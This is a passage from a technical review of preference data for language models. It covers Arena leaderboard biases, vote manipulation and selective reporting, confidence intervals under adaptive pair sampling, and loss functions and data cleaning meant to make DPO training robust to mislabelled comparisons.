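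Arena's mix of votes also changes over time. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles between two models, and it began counting those votes in May. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that these battles have longer, harder prompts, involve more coding, and never end in a tie. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, much as it does for style.

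### Private testing and manipulated votes

A developer can gain an advantage without influencing any votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that large companies could privately test several versions of a model on Arena and report only the best one. It also raised the problem of data leakage.

Selective reporting inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten identical versions and each gets about 3,000 votes, which gives a margin of error of ±11 points. By chance, the highest-scoring version will land nearly nine points above its true level on average. That is more than the gap between first and second place in November.

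Fresh votes correct this inflation because the luck that made one version look best doesn't carry over to them. In September 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the model has collected enough votes after its public release. Labeling a score doesn't remove the earlier votes, so some of the inflation can remain until new votes outweigh them.

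In its published response to Singh and colleagues, Arena describes how it decides which models to show. Favouring leading models keeps visitors happier and settles close contests sooner, but also gives those models more data than the rest.

Researchers have shown that a few hundred manipulated votes can change positions near the top of the leaderboard. Careless votes can change them too. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five positions.

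Proposed defences include requiring logins, limiting how often people can vote and looking for suspicious patterns. Since September 2025, Arena has discarded votes from people whose voting is statistically anomalous. It also discards votes where an answer reveals which model wrote it, and in January 2026 it began applying such filters more consistently. These filters make it harder to vote for a favourite company instead of the better answer. A method such as am-ELO could go further by giving erratic voters less weight instead of excluding them.

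Visitors can't request a particular contest, which gives Arena some of the protection of random assignment. But they can choose which ones to vote in, so a determined group could still concentrate on one model. Arena's changelog gives no figures for how much manipulation its filters catch.

### Intervals when the site chooses the pairs

Uneven sampling can also make rankings inaccurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that researchers there compared several ranking systems and found Bradley–Terry accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system from competitive gaming, gave the most consistent results. Arena's scoring software, released when the company was called LMArena, includes a reweighting step meant to treat models with fewer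 battles fairly.

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as in the earlier 55/45 example, the fitted ranking depends on which pairs people compare most often. Two sites with the same visitors and models could therefore publish different rankings, however many votes they collected.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair at that moment. A vote on a pair shown nine times as often gets one ninth of the weight. The scores then estimate what a Bradley–Terry fit would give if all pairs counted equally, even if the site chooses pairs based on earlier votes.

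They tested the correction on ten models, using a reward model to simulate 10,000 visitor votes per run. In one test, the site gave models in the top 30% three times the weight of the others when it picked a pair, a variant of the rule in Arena's response to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true value in 90% of runs. For the worst-covered of the 45 score differences, ordinary intervals did so in only 72% of runs, while corrected ones did so in 88%. When the site instead devoted 90% of its comparisons to the five leading models, the figures were 40% and 88%.

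The correction gives rarely shown pairs large weights, which makes the scores noisier. Sargent and colleagues recover some of the lost precision with a language-model judge. The judge predicts preferences on extra prompts that nobody voted on, and they use the human votes to estimate and subtract its bias. In the test that concentrated on the five leaders, this made the intervals 19% narrower. The method put all ten models in the right order in 36% of runs, compared with 29% without the judge.

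So even under favourable conditions, a ranking of ten models from 10,000 votes usually had at least one model in the wrong position. Real leaderboards with fewer votes per model can be far less certain. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the top-ranked model's possible positions ranged from 1 to 29.

These intervals rest on assumptions that a public website may not meet. Every pair of models must have some minimum chance of appearing, which the site can arrange. Prompts and preferences must also come from a population that stays the same, but Arena's new battles changed the mix of prompts. Sargent and colleagues leave shifting preferences to future work. Finally, each vote must be independent of the others, which isn't true when one person votes many times or a campaign coordinates votes.

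### From a ranking back to single judgements

Even a ranking known with certainty would predict individual votes poorly. On 22 November the leader was predicted to win 55% of its comparisons with the fifteenth-place model, so visitors comparing the two would choose the lower-placed model nearly half the time. Millions of votes can establish that this average preference exists, but can't make it stronger.

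A ranking can be stable even if the individual judgements behind it are unreliable. If someone reversed 9.2% of the results at random, a model that had won 60% of its comparisons would win about 58%. Every other win rate would move towards 50% in the same proportion, so the order would stay the same. But if a developer trained a reward model on those comparisons, about one label in eleven would be wrong.

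Jha therefore warns against treating a stable leaderboard as evidence that its labels are good enough for other uses, such as checking whether a language-model judge agrees with people. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer could thus raise a judge's measured accuracy by comparing it with crowdworkers instead of experts, even though both groups ranked the six models identically. Jha expects reward-model training to depend on the choice of annotators in the same way, but didn't test this.

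## Does robust treatment of preference data produce better-aligned models?

Robust training methods clearly help when researchers have deliberately flipped many of the labels. On ordinary preference data, the gains are smaller and less consistent, and nearly all of them were measured by AI judges. RORATRON repairs a table in which every pair has many comparisons, but a typical training set has only one comparison per pair. Most of the methods in this section therefore change the training loss rather than the data, so that wrong labels do less damage.

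### How much wrong labels hurt

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured the effect of wrong labels in a controlled experiment. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter reward model, whose preferences they treated as correct, to label pairs of responses from a 770-million-parameter language model. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's new answers to those it gave before training. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant.

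When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% and became harmful only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. It made little difference whether the errors were spread evenly or fell mostly on close pairs.

The pattern arises because random errors, as on a leaderboard, pull every preference towards one half but don't reverse it if they flip fewer than half of the labels. If they flip a share ε, the number of comparisons needed to detect a preference grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with noise-free labels, that is about 3 times as many comparisons at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

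Later papers often cite this study for the claim that a ten-point increase in noise can lower win rate by 30 points, but they usually omit that this happens only at very high noise levels. They also cite its figure of 20–40% noise in real datasets. That figure includes near-ties and differences of opinion, because any disagreement with a reference, such as an expert's judgement, is counted as an error.

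Newer models also perform worse when trained on noisy labels. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's result on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7%. Errors that follow a pattern can do far more harm, because they teach the model a rule, whereas random errors partly cancel out. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) flipped labels according to features of the responses, mainly their length. Flipping 10% of the labels this way in a cleaned version of HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, cut a small model's win rate over its starting point from 87% to 34%.

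### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same known probability ε of being flipped. Write L(a, b) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label puts a above b. Their corrected loss is

robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε) L(chosen, rejected) − ε L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the label as given, minus 0.33 times the loss for its reverse. If the model favours the truly better response by two points, the ordinary loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Four labels in five are correct, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, exactly the loss that clean labels would give.

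Plain DPO would learn the right order from these labels but understate the strength of the preference. Only 80% of the labels support the better response, so training stops widening the gap between the two responses at log 4 ≈ 1.39 points, where the model gives the better one an 80% chance of being preferred. The correction removes this limit.

The corrected loss doesn't protect the model from any particular wrong label, though. In the example, a flipped label has a weight of 1.21, compared with 0.88 under plain DPO. The corrected loss also has no lower limit, so a model that memorises a flipped label can keep reducing its loss by becoming more confident in the error.

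The guarantee covers simplified language models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features. With d parameters, n comparisons and a flip rate of ε, the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) if the data cover the features well. A flip rate of 20% multiplies this bound by 1.7, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 5. In tests on film reviews and HH with artificial flips, robust DPO performed better than plain DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues choose ε by cross-validation because nobody knows the true rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) applies the same idea of inverting the noise to both DPO and reward models.

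### Estimating the chance that each label is right

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, drop the known rate. They assume that annotator k's labels are right with an unknown probability η_k, whatever the pair. This is the CrowdBT model with the language model's own preferences in place of item scores. Training repeats these steps for each batch of data:

1. Compute p, the probability that the current model gives to the labelled preference.
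2. Combine it with the annotator's reliability to get w, the probability that the label is right: w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).
3. Train on the label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1 − w.
4. Move each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels.

For an annotator with a reliability of 90%, w is 55% if the model disagrees with a label by two points, so the label still counts as more likely right than wrong. If the model disagrees by four points, w falls to 14%. Cao and colleagues write that such a low weight reverses the direction of training. For DPO, however, w is always higher than p when η is above one half, so each step still moves the model towards the label, but so slightly for implausible labels that the method in effect ignores them.

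The theorem assumes that the language model already matches the true preferences perfectly, which is what training is meant to achieve. Under that assumption, the estimates of η converge to the true reliabilities. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat wrong labels as reliable.

They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on preference data built from UltraFeedback prompts, without adding noise. These data don't identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as one person's. With DPO, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama. Mistral's seven-point gain depends on the settings. Its win rate was only about 31% with other starting values for η, and ranged from 30.1% to 33.4% with other update speeds. The main results use the settings that did best on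 this benchmark, so two to five points is a more realistic estimate of Mistral's gain.

On MultiPref, which does identify its annotators, the gains were 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. Cao and colleagues didn't compare this with a version that gives everyone the same reliability, so it is unclear how much came from telling annotators apart. (The section "Can unreliable annotators be found and given less weight?" describes a similar uncertainty about Dawid–Skene.)

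Xu, Ye and colleagues let the chance of a flipped label depend on the pair instead of the annotator. A small auxiliary model predicts this chance from the responses' lengths, how unlikely they are under the language model, and the gap between their scores. The loss is the same as RE-PO's, except that the chance that the pair's label is not flipped replaces η.

They prove that training on the flawed labels has the same optimum as training on clean ones if the flip probabilities are right. They also prove that the auxiliary model converges to the right flip probabilities if the language model's preferences are right. Each theorem therefore assumes a condition that the other is supposed to establish.

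With 40% of the labels flipped, their method raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate over its starting point from 56.1% to 68.5%, and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 59.0%. The test suited the method well because a formula of the same type as the auxiliary model determined which labels were flipped, and the flips closely followed response length, the only feature the auxiliary model could use in these tests.

A robust method can do worse than no protection when the noise differs from the kind it was designed for. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels that the model rates as unlikely. Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO when label flips depended on length and affected at least 20% of the labels. A plausible reason is that the model learned the false rule about length, so Dr. DPO treated correct labels as outliers.

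### Letting outliers fade

Other methods limit the influence of implausible labels without estimating reliability. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reduces a label's weight when it strongly contradicts the model's prediction, and periodically discards the comparisons with the largest losses. It assumes that labels are flipped at random. With 40% artificial noise, its win rates fell by no more than 4%.

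Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further with Hölder-DPO. If s is the probability that the model gives to the labelled preference, the loss for one comparison is

Hölder-DPO loss = γ s^(1+γ) − (1 + γ) s^γ

With γ = 2, their default, it runs from 0 when the model finds the label impossible to −1 when it finds the label certain. The curve is flat at both ends, so a label that the model considers nearly impossible has almost no pull. The next table gives the pull of a label that contradicts the model, relative to one on a pair where the model is undecided:

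| Model prefers the other response by | Plain DPO | Robust DPO (ε = 0.2) | RE-PO (η = 0.9) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.88 |
| 2 points | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 0.18 |
| 4 points | 1.96 | 1.58 | 0.31 | 0.005 |

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that, with their method, the influence of a flipped label shrinks to zero as the probability the model gives that label approaches zero. They also prove that plain DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO lack this property. "Influence" here means the effect of adding a tiny amount of contamination to clean data. To cover heavy contamination, they assume that the true model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero.

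With 40% of the labels flipped in a multilingual chat dataset, Hölder-DPO reached win rates of 63.1% on a model with 8 billion parameters and 64.7% on one with 12 billion. Plain DPO reached 58.0% and 60.2%, and Robust DPO did slightly worse than plain DPO on both models.

### A flipped label can look like an honest one

All these methods have to separate wrong labels from honest judgements on close pairs, and one label per pair doesn't contain enough information to do that. Cai and Li (2025) give an example in *Users as Annotators*. Suppose a chatbot's users choose model A's answers over model B's 60% of the time. They may be paying attention and find A better in 60% of cases. Or A may always be better, but users pay attention only a fifth of the time and choose at random otherwise. Both cases produce the same data. Cai and Li separate them with outside knowledge, for instance by having experts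 judge a few dozen examples to estimate how often A is better.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which can be read in the same two ways. If every pair had a right answer and errors were independent, that rate would mean about 16% of the labels were wrong. The rate would be the same if nobody made a mistake and opinion on every pair were split 84 to 16.

The choice of reading affects what the model learns. Suppose all the labels are honest, but the developer uses a robust loss anyway. With unlimited data and fixed settings, the model would end up with these preferences:

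| Honest split of opinion | Plain DPO | RE-PO (η = 0.9) | Robust DPO (ε = 0.2) | Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 60% | 62.5% | 66.7% | approaches 100% |
| 90–10 | 90% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

In every case the model still prefers the majority's choice, but it becomes more certain than people are. Hölder-DPO is the extreme case, because at γ = 2 its loss rewards full confidence in whichever response has more support, however narrow the majority. This removes honest disagreement that a developer may want the model to reflect.

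A model must already be accurate to find the errors using its own judgement. Liang and colleagues calculate how accurate it must be under plain DPO. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preferences are 60–40, the model's probabilities must be within four percentage points of their final values before clean labels are sure to have lower losses than flipped ones. They call this a challenging requirement for a model that is still training.

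Hölder-DPO's noise estimates also depend on its settings. In a test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, it estimated 24% noise with γ = 2 and 44% with γ = 8. With the default setting, it estimated about 25% noise in the original HH data. Other researchers have reported similar levels, but the figure may include both labeling mistakes and comparisons that could reasonably go either way.

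Some tests avoided this difficulty. Xu, Ye and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with similar scores before flipping labels, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues did much the same with the film reviews. Once the close pairs are gone, a label that contradicts a good model is probably wrong, so the task is easier than it would be with real annotators.

### Results without artificial flips

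On labels that nobody has tampered with, most of these methods do about as well as plain DPO:

| Method | Model and data | Plain DPO | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback prompts | 28.5% | 28.1% |
| | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback prompts | 28.5% | 30.1% |
| | Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback prompts | 40.8% | 39.3% |
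| RE-PO | Mistral-7B, MultiPref | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| | Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Pair-dependent flips | Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| | Pythia-1B, cleaned HH | 87.0% | 88.7% |

The first six rows show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the last two show win rates over the starting model, so the groups aren't comparable. RE-PO has the best record, but its developers ran the tests of robust DPO and Hölder-DPO and may have tuned those methods less carefully than their own.

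Differences of two or three points are also hard to distinguish from luck. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models five times with each method and tested them on school mathematics problems. Robust DPO scored 1.1 points higher than plain DPO on average, but plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. The difference was far from statistically significant.

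Robust training can do worse than standard training when the preference data contains little noise. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), the robust variants did slightly worse than plain DPO at low noise and overtook it only at high noise. A developer who doesn't know the noise rate can't tell in advance which method will do better.

Cleaning the data first may work as well as using a special loss. Fujisawa and colleagues used Hölder-DPO only to find suspect comparisons in HH, then removed them. Plain DPO on the remaining data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, about a quarter of the labels in HH and a fifth in a summarisation dataset, and DPO's win rates improved on both. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) trained a better model on a selected tenth of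 UltraFeedback's prompts than on all of them.

Filtering also has limits. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in quality. This helped when errors fell mostly on close pairs, even though it discarded over half of the data, but it did not help when labels were flipped purely at random. The researchers also measured the gap with the same reward model that defined the correct preferences and scored the results, an advantage that no developer has. When developers select or relabel data with an ordinary model, the result depends on whether that model is right.

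### Win rates, safety and honesty

AI judges measured almost all of these gains. These judges may share biases with the training labels, such as favoring long or flattering responses (see "Can aggregation correct errors that most annotators share?"), and a method that learned those biases more faithfully would then look better. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref test with a second AI judge and found similar gains. The gains are therefore less likely to come from a quirk of one judge, but they could still come from a bias that both share.

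A win rate can also hide a model's failure to learn preferences. In Xu, Ye and colleagues' test of Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels cut plain DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs from 68.2% to 51.9%, barely better than guessing. Its AI-judged win rate fell only from 67.0% to 64.4%.

Few studies look at safety separately. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trained models for safety with up to 40% of the labels flipped. Plain DPO deteriorated sharply, and existing robust methods also got worse at the highest noise levels. The method that held up best used a separate reward model unaffected by the corrupted labels. This helps developers who have a trustworthy reward model, but such a model would already solve much of the problem. Even this study reports its noise results as win rates, and none of the studies discussed here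 seems to have tested whether robust training makes models more honest.

Cleaning could also make a model less safe. Fujisawa and colleagues found that many of the HH comparisons their method flagged involved harmful or unethical requests that a model ought to refuse. Often both responses supplied the information, so annotators had no good option and ranked them inconsistently. Removing these pairs raised the win rate, but it also left fewer examples of the requests for which a safety-minded developer most needs a clear signal. It would be better to add a refusal as a response option for each of these prompts and collect new comparisons.
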